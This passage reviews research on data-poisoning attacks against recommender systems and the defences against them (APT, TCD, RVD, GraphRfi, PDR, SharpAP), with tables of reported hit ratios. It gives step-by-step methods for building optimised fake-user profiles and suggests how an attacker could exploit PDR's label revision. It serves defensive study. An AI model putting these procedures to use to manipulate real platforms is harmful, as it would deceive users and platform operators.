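Two later papers that share authors with the APT paper propose other defences and report results for each attack separately, but neither compares its defence with APT. Attack papers from 2026 have since tested APT.

### Infmix, an attack built with the same tool

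Wu, Lian and colleagues (2023) present both APT and an attack, Infmix, in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems*. Infmix uses influence functions to find harmful users instead of the helpful ones APT looks for.

Infmix first uses a method called Usermix to make candidate profiles by blending the ratings of two users. If one user's ratings for three films are 5, 0 and 3 (0 means unrated) and another's are 1, 4 and 3, an equal blend is 3, 2 and 3. The candidates look fairly realistic because they are based on real users' ratings, and the attacker needs data on only a few of them. Infmix then estimates how much each candidate would help the attack and keeps the most harmful ones.

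Wu and colleagues tested Infmix on six recommenders and four datasets. The paper's abstract describes the attack and defence experiments separately and doesn't mention a test of Infmix against APT. The five attacks in the 2021 experiments didn't include Infmix, which came out two years later. It would be useful to know whether APT's users offset the ones that Infmix selects, since both methods estimate influence by extrapolating from a trained model.

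### The cost of simulating a strong attacker

A more thorough defence would run an optimised attack repeatedly during training, so that the simulated users adapt as the model changes. But each attack is itself a two-level optimisation problem, which the defender would have to solve while training the real recommender.

Suppose a defender trains on MovieLens-1M for 40 passes and simulates the DP attack once per pass, with fake users equal to 3% of the 6,040 real ones. The DP attack trains a model for each of the 181 fake users, so 40 passes require 7,240 training runs. Those runs cover only one target film, and the defender doesn't know which of the 3,706 films an attacker will promote.

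Researchers therefore look for cheaper approximations. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* proposes CoAttack, which builds all the fake users in one training run:

1. Fill the fake profiles with ratings drawn from the distribution of real ones.
2. Train a model briefly on the real and fake data.
3. Continue training with the attacker's loss added to the ordinary loss.
4. Give each fake user the items with the highest predicted ratings.

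In the example above, this would reduce 7,240 training runs to 40. The shortcut is to train the simulated model partly to help the attacker, although a real victim model is never trained that way. Even so, CoAttack beat the DP attack in all six comparisons in which the attacker could see 40% of the ratings. Some margins were large (44.3% against 6.0% for unpopular films on the FilmTrust data), and one was practically zero.

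Neither attack was always the strongest one to simulate. For randomly chosen targets on MovieLens-1M, both reached a hit ratio of about 24.8%, while the average attack reached 27.3% with random fillers and no optimisation. A defender who uses a compute-intensive simulation may therefore still be training against the weaker attack.

### Adding ratings that two models agree on

The same paper proposes Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD), which simulates ratings rather than attackers. TCD trains three recommenders side by side. When two of them predict the same whole-star rating for a film that a user hasn't rated, TCD adds that rating to the third model's training data. The extra ratings are meant to dilute the fake ones, much as APT's ERM users are.

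TCD's results vary with the attack. The tests on MovieLens-1M promoted five unpopular films with 3% fake users and measured hits in the top fifty:

| Attack | No defence | TCD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| Influential-user | 94.9% | 2.9% |
| DP | 97.4% | 14.4% |
| CoAttack | 99.0% | 80.5% |

On MovieLens-1M, TCD almost eliminated the influential-user attack as well as the random one, but CoAttack kept most of its effect. On the smaller MovieLens-100K, TCD reduced all four attacks to below 0.4%. To save time, the MovieLens-1M tests used only 20% of the ratings that the models agreed on, which might explain part of the difference.

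In principle, TCD has the same weakness as APT. If an attack causes two of the models to give the target a high rating, TCD adds that rating to the third model's training data. On MovieLens-1M with randomly chosen targets, CoAttack's hit ratio was higher with TCD (35.9%) than without it (at most 24.8%).

### Real-time Vicinal Defense

*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* proposes Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD), which corrects the model just before it makes a recommendation. For each user, RVD finds the $k$ users with the closest embeddings, trains the model a little more on their data, makes the recommendation, and then restores the original parameters. It does not change the original training or use simulated users.

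This should weaken the attack if most of a user's neighbours are real. With 3% fake users spread evenly and $k=12$, the setting for MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation, about 70% of users would have no fake neighbours. An attacker could give particular real users more fake neighbours by making the fake users resemble them.

In the tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the data and the model, but not of the defence. The table shows target hit ratios for matrix factorisation with 3% fake users, in the top 50 for MovieLens-1M and the top 500 for Yelp. Trimmed factorisation, a 2010 method by Cheng and Hurley, ignores the ratings with the largest errors during training. Robust factorisation, a 2017 method, changes the training objective to make the model less sensitive to manipulation.

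| Defence | MovieLens, random | MovieLens, influential-user | MovieLens, Infmix | Yelp, random | Yelp, influential-user | Yelp, Infmix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| APR | 2.9% | 46.2% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| Trimmed factorisation | 67.1% | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.9% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| Robust factorisation | 21.2% | 16.6% | 2.7% | 41.0% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
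| RVD | 0.4% | 0.2% | 56.4% | 18.5% | 17.0% | 19.8% |

Two of these defences work very well against random fillers but fail against other attacks. On MovieLens-1M, APR almost eliminates the random attack but has almost no effect on Infmix. On Yelp, trimming cuts the random attack to 0.9% but leaves the influential-user attack at 96.6%. Trimming would produce this pattern if ratings with random fillers had large errors and optimised ones didn't, though the paper doesn't report which ratings trimming ignored.

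APR and trimming each do the opposite on the other dataset. On Yelp, APR has no effect on random fillers but cuts the influential-user attack to 56.9%. On MovieLens-1M, trimming works much better against Infmix than against random fillers, and robust factorisation also does best against Infmix. No single ranking of the attacks from easy to hard holds for every defence.

RVD has the lowest hit ratio in four of the six columns, but Infmix still reaches 56.4% against it on MovieLens-1M. Without the influence estimate, which Infmix uses to choose the most harmful blends of real profiles, the attack reaches only 4.2%, so blending alone wasn't enough to get past RVD in this test. The estimate doesn't always help the attacker, though. Against trimming on the same data, Infmix reaches 20.0% with it and 100% without it.

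How well RVD works also depends on the recommender. On Yelp, it cut every attack on AutoRec, a neural network, from 100% to 0.2% or less. With CDAE, another neural network, Infmix still reached 91.9% after the defence, and random fillers reached 34.0%.

The paper proves a bound on how close the extra training brings the model to the best fit for the neighbours' data. The proof assumes a convex loss, which means training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, but matrix factorisation's loss isn't convex when it learns user and item embeddings together. The bound also helps only if the neighbours are mostly real users. The number of neighbours ranged from 7 to 900 depending on the model and dataset, and for matrix factorisation on FilmTrust it was 650 out of 796 real users. A defender would have to choose this number without knowing what attack to expect.

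RVD avoids the computation needed to simulate attacks but makes every recommendation slower. On Yelp, the time per user rose from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds with matrix factorisation and from 0.16 to 1.27 seconds with CDAE. The paper calls this delay negligible for one user, but the Yelp data have only 14,575 users, and a large platform would incur the delay millions of times a day. The paper suggests storing each user's neighbours and updating them periodically. That would avoid searching for neighbours each time but not the extra training, and fake users among the stored neighbours would stay there until the next update.

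## How an attack built against GraphRfi defeated it

GraphRfi had mixed results against attacks designed for other recommenders. In *How Fraudster Detection Contributes to Robust Recommendation*, Lai and Zhou (2022) designed MetaC, an attack against GraphRfi itself. They traced MetaC's success to errors in the labels used to train GraphRfi's fraud detector, and proposed a repair called PDR.

### A detector that sets the weights

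*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2020) presents GraphRfi, a system built for star ratings. It has two parts that train together. The first is a graph network that builds each user's embedding from the items they have rated and each item's embedding from the users who have rated it, then predicts the rating any user would give any item. A user's embedding starts as statistics about their behaviour, such as the number of products rated, the spread of the ratings and the number of helpful votes on their reviews.

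The second part is the detector, a set of five small decision trees whose branches are graded instead of yes-or-no, so that gradients can pass through them. It takes the user's embedding and the average squared error of the recommender's predictions for that user, and estimates $w_u$, the probability that the user is genuine. The error is included because genuine users should behave consistently, so a user whose ratings are hard to predict is more likely to be a fraudster.

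GraphRfi then uses $w_u$ as the user's weight in the rating loss. With $\mathcal E$ for the set of ratings and $\mathcal U$ for the set of users, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal E} w_u(\hat r_{ui}-r_{ui})^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\ell_u$$

Here $\ell_u$ is $-\ln w_u$ if the user's label is "genuine" and $-\ln(1-w_u)$ if it is "fraudster". A suspicious user loses influence but stays in the data, so wrongly suspecting a real user does less harm than deleting their account would.

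The fraud labels came from Yelp's filter for fake reviews and from votes on how helpful Amazon reviews were. On Yelp, the detector caught 99.2% of fraudsters with random fillers. But Zhang and colleagues had made these fraudsters by rewriting the ratings of users already labelled as fraudsters, and had trained the detector on others of the same kind. Each fraudster's target was the most popular item the user had rated, so the fraudsters didn't have to share a target. The robustness tests measured errors in predicted ratings, not whether a target appeared in more people's recommendation lists.

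### How MetaC builds a fake user

MetaC has to choose both the items that a fake user rates and the number of stars for each. Neither choice has a gradient, so MetaC replaces each rating with five probabilities, one for each number of stars. The procedure is:

1. Give every fake user a list of five probabilities for every item, starting from ratings drawn at random around the real average.
2. Train a copy of the recommender for 100 steps. The copy treats the most probable number of stars as the fake user's rating and weights that rating by its probability.
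3. At each step, hold the model's parameters fixed and compute how changes in the probabilities would affect the attacker's loss, which is the one Tang and colleagues used. Add up the 100 gradients.
4. Adjust the probabilities using this sum, rescale each list so that it adds up to 1, and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, take the most probable number of stars for each item and keep the 15 items for which that probability is highest.

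For example, the list (0, 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.7) becomes five stars with a probability of 0.7, and (0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0) becomes three stars with a probability of 0.6. If the fake user can rate only one more item, MetaC keeps the five-star rating.

Step 3 holds the parameters fixed, so it leaves out the effect of retraining. In matrix factorisation, fake data had no other effect. In a graph network, a fake rating also has a direct effect, because it adds a link between the fake user and the item, which immediately changes the item's embedding. When the victim is matrix factorisation, MetaC instead traces the gradient back through all 100 training steps, much as the Rev attack does.

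Lai and Zhou give the attacker full knowledge of the real data and the recommendation algorithm, but they don't use that knowledge to hide the fake users. Lai's later account of the same work, in *Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2025), says that MetaC's design ignores how noticeable the fake users are. The training loss for the attacker's copy also has no term for the fraud detector.

### Results on undefended matrix factorisation

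Lai and Zhou first tested MetaC on matrix factorisation without a defence. The YelpCHI dataset has 38,063 users and covers 201 restaurants and hotels in Chicago. The Movies dataset has 39,578 users and 71,187 films and television programmes from Amazon. The table gives the percentage of users with a target item in their top fifty recommendations, averaged over five target items. The DP attack is called PoisonT in these tests.

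| Fake users | YelpCHI, random | YelpCHI, DP | YelpCHI, MetaC | Movies, random | Movies, DP | Movies, MetaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.3% | 44.6% | 47.1% | 61.4% | 37.6% | 38.6% | 40.9% |
| 0.5% | 52.9% | 52.3% | 77.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% | 52.2% |
| 0.7% | 58.4% | 66.1% | 86.4% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 82.8% |
| 1% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 92.9% | 41.8% | 44.5% | 95.7% |
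| 2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 97.2% | 78.7% | 92.9% | 98.6% |

The ratios are high even without an attack. On YelpCHI, a list of fifty covers a quarter of the catalogue. On Movies it covers only a tiny fraction, so a ratio of 20.0% without an attack suggests that one of the five targets was already on almost everyone's list. Many other Movies results are close to 40%, which would fit two targets out of five, so the Movies percentages may reflect what happened to a handful of films.

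MetaC's lead over random fillers shrinks at the largest budget. On YelpCHI, it falls from 25 percentage points with 1% fake users to 6 with 2%. MetaC has little room left to improve by then, while attacks with random fillers are still improving. A defender who tested only a 2% attack on YelpCHI might conclude that the choice of fillers hardly matters.

The difference looks much larger if we compare how many accounts each attack needs. On YelpCHI, random fillers with 2% fake users are still slightly less effective than MetaC with 1%. On Movies, random fillers with 2% are less effective than MetaC with 0.7%. Optimising the fillers therefore lets an attacker get the same result with less than half as many accounts, and on Movies with about a third.

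Not every optimised attack has this advantage. Trial Attack, which trains a neural network to generate convincing fake users, beat random fillers at the smaller percentages of fake users, but at 2% it reached only 79.0% on YelpCHI and 62.0% on Movies, well below random fillers on both.

MetaC had the highest hit ratio against GraphRfi at every budget on both datasets. Its lead was clearer for top-ten lists than for top-fifty lists, and results varied more between runs on the Movies dataset.

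### The fake users that the labels missed

GraphRfi needs a label for each user before it can train. Lai and Zhou assume that the defender has already identified 30% of the attacker's fake users. The other 70% get the label "genuine". With 1% fake users on YelpCHI, that would be about 114 fakes labelled correctly and 266 labelled genuine. The detector also trains on fraudsters who were in the data before the attack, up to 7,739 of them on YelpCHI.

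Whether 30% is a fair assumption depends on the screening method. FAP caught almost none of the fake users in *AlignPoison*. In the original GraphRfi tests, it caught 1.4% of the random-filler fraudsters on Yelp and 27% on Amazon. DegreeSAD, a detector trained on labelled examples, caught 92% on Yelp.

Errors of this kind are common in fraud detection. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) uses the term "hidden fraud" for fraud labelled innocent because nobody has found it yet. These errors depend on the individual case and its connections, so they aren't spread evenly. On a real platform, the missed fake users would probably be those that look most like real people.

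#### An example with one missed fake

Suppose a fake user has rated 15 items and the recommender's predictions for them have an average squared error of 1. The Yelp data in the original GraphRfi tests have about 9.07 ratings per user, and the best value of $\lambda$ was 5. Multiplying the loss by the total number of ratings, this user contributes

$$15w-45.4\ln(1-w)\ \text{ if labelled fraudster},\qquad 15w-45.4\ln w\ \text{ if labelled genuine}$$

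With the correct label, the loss is lowest when $w$ is 0, so the fake user has no weight in training. With the wrong label, the fake user adds 76 to the loss when $w$ is 0.2 but only 15 when $w$ is 1. Training therefore raises the weight to 1, even though the fake ratings then count five times as much as they did at 0.2.

Only a very large prediction error can prevent this. In this example, the weight stays at 1 until the average squared error passes 3, or predictions are off by about 1.7 stars. This threshold is lower when users have fewer ratings on average. With the same $\lambda$, it would be about 0.6 on YelpCHI, so a missed fake there could lose some weight if the recommender predicted its ratings badly.

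A real detector can't set each user's weight separately, because all users share its parameters. It may give a missed fake a high suspicion score at first because the account resembles the labelled fakes. Lai and Zhou tracked these scores during GraphRfi's training and found that correctly labelled fraudsters kept high scores, while the scores of missed fakes fell steadily until they were close to those of real users.

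GraphRfi's design can also reinforce a wrong label. When the detector misses a fake account and the account gains weight, the recommender fits its ratings more closely, and the prediction error on them falls. The detector treats high error as a sign of fraud, so the account then looks more genuine.

Mu and colleagues found that a recommender can learn fake users faster than real ones, so a large prediction error may not be a good sign of fraud. A detector that looks for unpredictable users could then suspect real people instead of fake profiles.

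#### A second route through the graph

Lai and Zhou also say that attacks on GraphRfi can succeed whatever share of the fake users the defender identifies. Wrong labels can't fully explain this, because they matter less as the defender catches more fakes.

GraphRfi's equations suggest another explanation. The weight $w_u$ reduces a user's influence on the loss, but the user's links stay in the graph. The target's embedding still depends on everyone who has rated the target, so a fake user with a weight of zero could still affect the target's score. MetaC's gradient also measures this effect, since it holds the trained parameters fixed. Trust-GRS also reduces suspicious users' influence in the graph.

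Removing the identified fake users would close this route. Lai and Zhou tried this, and it sometimes worked better than ordinary GraphRfi and sometimes worse. They explain that it also removes examples the detector could learn from. They didn't measure how much of MetaC's effect came through the graph and how much through the loss.

### PDR treats labels as uncertain

PDR (Posterior-Detection Recommender) keeps GraphRfi's weights but drops its assumption that every label is correct. The journal version, *Toward Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2023), presents its detector as a plug-in for different recommenders.

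PDR turns each label into a starting probability. A user labelled as a fraudster has a 99% chance of being one, and a user labelled as genuine has a 20% chance. Write $p_u(c)$ for this starting probability, where $c$ is either "fake" or "genuine", and $q_u(c)$ for the detector's own estimate. PDR replaces GraphRfi's detector loss with

$$\sum_u\sum_c q_u(c)\,\ln\frac{\sum_j q_j(c)}{p_u(c)}$$

The $p_u(c)$ in the denominator adds a limited penalty for disagreeing with the label. In GraphRfi, the loss grows without limit as the detector becomes certain that a user labelled genuine is fake. In PDR, the loss for calling that user fake is only $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, higher than the loss for calling the user genuine.

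The sum in the numerator favours the class that currently has fewer users. For a user labelled genuine, a small shift towards "fake" lowers the loss only if the detector currently classes fewer than a fifth of all users as fake. About 20% of users in the original YelpCHI data have a fraud label, so a small shift in either direction barely changes the loss, and the user's behaviour can determine the classification. In Movies the share is 50%, so the loss pushes users labelled genuine towards "genuine". This could make missed fakes harder to find on Movies.

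The 20% starting probability is also much too high for these experiments. With 2% fake users on YelpCHI and 30% of them identified, fewer than 2% of the users labelled genuine would belong to the attacker. A defender wouldn't know the true figure, and the best setting could differ between attacks.

#### How PDR revises the labels

Lai and Zhou found that the detector's estimates eventually drifted back towards the starting probabilities. PDR therefore revises the starting probabilities once the detector separates the two groups of labelled users reasonably well. If $p$ is a user's current starting probability of being fake and $q$ is the detector's estimate, the new value is

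$$\begin{aligned}0.95p+0.05q&\quad\text{if } q>0.85\\0.95p-0.05(1-q)&\quad\text{if } q<0.4\end{aligned}$$

Otherwise $p$ stays the same. The two thresholds then move gradually to 1 and 0.2, so that later changes need more confidence. (The printed formulas would make both thresholds jump there at once, but the text describes a gradual change.)

Under this rule, a user's assigned probability of being fake falls more easily than it rises. If the upper threshold rises by 0.025 at each update, it reaches 1 after six updates, and no estimate can exceed it after that. A missed fake's assigned probability can therefore rise only from 0.2 to about 0.41, even if the detector gives a 100% chance that the user is fake every time. But if the detector gives a 10% chance, the assigned probability falls from 0.2 to zero in four updates, leaving PDR with the same wrong label as GraphRfi.

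#### How much the repair helps

With GraphRfi as the recommender, PDR had the lowest target hit ratios of the defences tested, and the fake users that were missed still had high suspicion scores. PDR also did better than adversarial training, and its results on YelpCHI improved as the defender identified more of the fake users.

Lai and Zhou then added PDR to matrix factorisation and compared it with a version of the detector that treats the labels as certain, as GraphRfi does. The table gives target hit ratios in the top ten, which are 21.4% on YelpCHI and 18.3% on Movies without an attack.

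| Data and attack | Fake users | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpCHI, DP | 1% | 30.2% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
| YelpCHI, DP | 2% | 46.7% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| YelpCHI, MetaC | 1% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| YelpCHI, MetaC | 2% | 88.0% | 40.1% | 36.4% |
| Movies, DP | 1% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| Movies, DP | 2% | 40.7% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Movies, MetaC | 1% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |
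| Movies, MetaC | 2% | 92.3% | 62.4% | 55.7% |

On Movies with 2% fake users, PDR keeps the DP attack to less than four percentage points above the clean ratio, but MetaC still reaches 55.7%, about three times the clean ratio. With 1% fake users, PDR barely reduces MetaC's effect. Testing only the DP attack would have made PDR look like a nearly complete solution.

On YelpCHI, most of the improvement comes from adding a detector. With 2% fake users, a detector with fixed labels cuts MetaC from 88.0% to 40.1%, and PDR, which treats the labels as uncertain, lowers it by less than four more points.

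That is hard to reconcile with the idea that every missed fake regains its full weight. If the detector stopped only the 30% of fake users with correct labels, an attack with 2% fake users should still work about as well as an undefended attack with 1.4%. But an undefended attack with only 1% fake users reaches a hit ratio of 70.1%, far above the 40.1% measured with fixed labels. The detector must have limited many of the missed fakes too, at least with matrix factorisation. On Movies, fixed labels helped the defence less, and with 0.7% fake users they even raised MetaC's hit ratio from 42.4% to 45.6%.

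### PDR never faced an attack built against it

These experiments assume that the attacker knows the recommendation algorithm, which would include PDR once a platform had adopted it. According to Lai, PDR faced MetaC with the graph recommender, and both MetaC and DP with matrix factorisation. Neither Lai and Zhou nor Lai describes a test in which MetaC optimised its fake users against a copy of PDR.

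The results therefore show how well PDR works against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. An attacker who knew about PDR could get hit ratios at least as high as those in the table, since they could use the same fake users.

An attacker could try to exploit PDR's rule for revising labels by adding PDR's detector to the private copy of the recommender and penalising any fake user whose estimated probability of being fake rises above 0.2. PDR would then lower the starting probabilities of the fake users it missed and give those users more weight. But the penalty might also make the fake users worse at promoting the target, and only an experiment could show which effect is larger. Matrix factorisation with PDR takes about two minutes to train on YelpCHI, so a first test probably wouldn't need much computing time.

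## Optimised attacks on models the attacker has never seen

A good objection to the results for optimised attacks is that fake users tuned on a surrogate may fail on the real system, while random fillers don't depend on a surrogate. If optimised attacks lose their advantage on unfamiliar models, defenders could reasonably prepare mainly for random fillers.

Early experiments didn't establish whether optimised attacks work on models the attacker has never seen. Huang and colleagues tested transfer by changing only the number of neural-network layers in the victim model, so the attacker still knew the algorithm and the training data. Tang and colleagues attacked quite different kinds of model, and random fillers sometimes did as well as their optimised Rev attack.

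In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues tuned the Rev attack on a surrogate model, WRMF (a weighted form of matrix factorisation), using the MovieLens-1M data. When the victim was also WRMF, the attack raised the top-ten hit ratio by 32% over the clean system. The rise was only 16% on matrix factorisation trained with the BPR ranking loss, 22% on LightGCN and 18% on SGL, a graph recommender with an extra self-supervised training task. They conclude that the fake users overfit the surrogate.

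The results on the Gowalla check-ins don't fit this explanation. The Rev attack raised the top-twenty hit ratio by 13% on WRMF, the surrogate, and by 67% on LightGCN, which the attacker had never seen. An unfamiliar model can therefore be easier to attack than the surrogate.

### Tuning against the worst nearby model

Xie and colleagues' method, SharpAP, adds one step to an existing attack. Ideally, the attacker would find the well-trained recommender on which the fake users work worst and improve them against that one. Searching all possible recommenders is infeasible, so SharpAP searches only the parameters close to the trained surrogate's. With $\hat X$ for the fake data, $\theta^*$ for the surrogate's trained parameters and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works, the problem is

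$$\min_{\hat X}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\Delta)$$

where $\theta^*$ still comes from ordinary training on the real and fake data together. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data.
2. Move its parameters a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the attacker's loss fastest.
3. At this shifted point, compute how changes to the fake profiles would lower the loss, and adjust the profiles.
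4. Keep only the highest-scoring items for each fake user, up to the limit on profile size.

Defenders use APR to perturb embeddings in much the same way. The extra step adds little time to the attack. On MovieLens-1M, it lengthened the Rev attack from 465 to 483 seconds.

Suppose one set of fake profiles has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate, and the loss rises nearby with a slope of 20. Another set has a loss of 1.2 and a slope of 2. An ordinary attack selects the first set. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the worst nearby losses are about 2.0 and 1.3, so SharpAP selects the second.

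### How close the victim would have to be

Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound. If the victim's parameters $\theta^v$ lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and the slope of the attack loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^v)\le\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\rVert+\tfrac12L\epsilon^2$$

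The first term is the loss on the surrogate, the second is the most that loss can rise if its slope stays constant, and the third allows for curvature. SharpAP approximately minimises the first two together. The inequality is sound, but its usefulness depends on the victim model being that close to the surrogate. Xie and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because different recommenders learn embeddings from the same data.

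The experiments used $\epsilon=0.05$. Their version of MovieLens-1M has 6,014 real users and 3,232 films, so this distance limits the combined movement of 9,246 embeddings. If they all move equally, each can move by about 0.0005.

Two recommenders that make exactly the same recommendations can be much further apart than that just because their embeddings are rotated differently. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change their inner products, so training doesn't favour one rotation over another. If the embeddings have length 1, a random rotation typically moves each of them by about 1.4, which makes the total distance about 136, or 2,700 times the permitted radius.

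In *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025), Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues trained BPR models on successive six-month windows of MovieLens ratings. They could not use embeddings from one version to find similar films in another until they rotated the embeddings to align them. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) uses the same property to keep the meaning of each embedding dimension stable between retrainings without changing predictions.

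The assumption can be partly repaired. The attack loss depends only on the scores, so we can rotate the victim's embeddings to match the surrogate's as closely as possible before measuring the distance. Maystre and colleagues proved how well this works. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be two models' embeddings of the same $N$ users and items, each with $D$ numbers, and let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square difference between the models' inner products over all pairs. Then some rotation or reflection $Q$ gives

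$$\frac1N\sum_i\lVert Qx_i-y_i\rVert^2\le\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$$

Two models with nearly the same inner products are therefore close after alignment. But for this theorem to guarantee a total distance of 0.05 on MovieLens-1M, with 64 numbers per embedding, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00000002 or less. The pairs also include user-user and item-item pairs, whose inner products the recommender never uses as predictions.

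WRMF and BPR are unlikely to agree that closely. WRMF pulls scores towards one for items a user has chosen and towards zero for the rest, while BPR only pushes the chosen items' scores above the others. The two models can therefore rank items identically with very different scores. If their embeddings have different numbers of entries, the distance in the bound is undefined.

Even retraining the same model does more than rotate its embeddings. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) compared each user's and item's ten nearest neighbours across several trainings of BPR matrix factorisation. Rotation alone wouldn't change these neighbours. On MovieLens-1M, the average overlap corresponded to about eight shared neighbours out of ten. For users in another dataset, it corresponded to fewer than five.

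The bound therefore doesn't explain why SharpAP should work on a different kind of recommender. Fake profiles that still work after small changes to the surrogate may also work after larger ones, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Results on MovieLens-1M

Xie and colleagues counted only five-star ratings as interactions. The attacker promotes five randomly chosen films by adding 60 fake users (1%), each of whom interacts with up to 38 films. A hit means at least one of the five films appears in a user's top twenty recommendations. The surrogate is always WRMF. SimGCL is another graph recommender, with self-supervised training.

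| Victim model | Clean | Random | Rev | Rev with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 6.20% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 2.96% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.16% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.75% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 1.59% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

On BPR, the defender's objection holds for the ordinary Rev attack, which beats random fillers by 0.37 percentage points, less than the 0.5-point spread reported for random fillers. SharpAP beats them by 1.38 points, well outside that spread. The clean system shows a target film to about 177 users. Random fillers raise that to 178, Rev to 200 and SharpAP to 261.

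The paper reports that SharpAP raises the hit ratio over the clean system by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF. Compared with the Rev attack, the increases are 30% and 5%. The 5% gain on WRMF is no larger than the spread, as one would expect from a method meant to help on unfamiliar models.

Adding SharpAP also strengthened four other optimised attacks. On BPR, their hit ratios rose from 3.07–3.44% to 4.21–4.48%, so the improvement doesn't seem specific to the Rev attack.

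The attacker's choice of surrogate still matters. With LightGCN as the surrogate, the ordinary Rev attack improved from 4.91% to 5.32% on LightGCN but fell from 3.33% to 3.11% on BPR. SharpAP again beat Rev on every victim, but these figures should be read with some caution because SharpAP's results on WRMF and BPR are identical to those with the other surrogate, and the clean ratio for SimGCL is 2.42% instead of 1.52%.

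Xie and colleagues also tested how $\epsilon$ affected attacks on a LightGCN victim. The attack benefited little when $\epsilon$ was too small and weakened when it was too large. A real attacker would have to choose $\epsilon$ without seeing the victim's results.

#### How many people the attack reaches

Most of the gain comes from films that are already popular. When Xie and colleagues drew the targets from the most popular fifth, SharpAP achieved a hit ratio of 7.62% on BPR, compared with 5.51% for Rev. For targets in the other four-fifths, SharpAP achieved 0.48% and Rev 0.41%, or about 29 people compared with 25.

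The effects on Amazon's book data are smaller still. The hit ratio on BPR is 0.116% on the clean system, 0.117% with random fillers, 0.125% with Rev and 0.140% with SharpAP. That dataset has 52,643 users, so SharpAP's 526 fake accounts get a target book recommended to about 13 more people. SharpAP beats the other attacks in the comparison, but an attacker might not find so small a gain worth the effort.

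### SharpAP against three defences

Xie and colleagues then tested the attack on defended systems. The PCA defence detects and removes fake users with principal component analysis, which summarises the main patterns in the data. APT adds simulated users that lower the training loss, and PamaCF perturbs embeddings by an amount that depends on each user's embedding length. The table gives hit ratios for top-ten lists on MovieLens-1M.

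| Defence | BPR, Rev | BPR, SharpAP | LightGCN, Rev | LightGCN, SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.81% | 1.86% | 2.59% |
| PCA | 1.21% | 1.62% | 1.84% | 2.41% |
| APT | 1.13% | 1.54% | 1.70% | 2.53% |
| PamaCF | 1.19% | 1.46% | 1.67% | 2.16% |

PamaCF defends best against SharpAP on both models, but SharpAP still reaches more people under PamaCF, PCA or APT than Rev does with no defence.

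The table has no clean ratios, which makes the defences look weaker than they are, because some users would see a target film without any attack and a defence has no reason to prevent that. The percentages that Xie and colleagues give for the Rev attack at the start of their paper imply clean ratios of about 1.08% on BPR and 1.52% on LightGCN. If those apply here, PamaCF removes nearly half of the hits that SharpAP adds on BPR and about 40% on LightGCN.

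By the same estimate, APT removes almost half of the hits that Rev adds on LightGCN but only about 6% of those that SharpAP adds. A defender who had tested APT only against Rev would have expected much better protection against SharpAP. But these differences are small, and the table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs. The defences may also change the clean ratio.

SharpAP also outperformed Rev when the attacker wanted to promote popular films to women but not to men. On BPR, the gap between the two groups' hit ratios was 3.62 percentage points with SharpAP, compared with 1.53 with Rev. The PamaCF defence reduced SharpAP's gap to 2.34 points, which was still larger than Rev's gap without a defence.

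SharpAP is designed for unfamiliar recommenders, and a defended recommender is one kind, but Xie and colleagues didn't optimise the fake users against any of the three defences. The attacker's private copy had no PCA filter, APT users or PamaCF perturbations. An attack tuned with those in place might do better.

The defence test also leaves out random fillers, so it can't show whether these defences handle them better than they handle SharpAP. On the undefended BPR model, random fillers reached only about one more person than the clean system did, so even a useless defence would have appeared to succeed against them.

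### Other ways to build coherent fake users

Attackers can also rely less on a surrogate. In *AlignPoison*, for instance, the attacker can send invented histories to the deployed recommender and see what it recommends. Three other recent attacks build fake users whose choices fit together in some way. Their papers report tests against detectors but not against training methods such as APT or PamaCF.

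#### Generating users with a diffusion model

*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates fake users with a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. The attack, DLDA, first trains a private recommender on a quarter of the data to obtain embeddings. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from real users' embeddings so that it can later turn pure noise into an embedding for a plausible new user. It is guided by the embeddings of the target item and of a real user who chose that item. An extra term in the loss keeps the fake users from looking too much alike. To build each fake profile, the attack picks the items that best match the generated embedding and adds the target.

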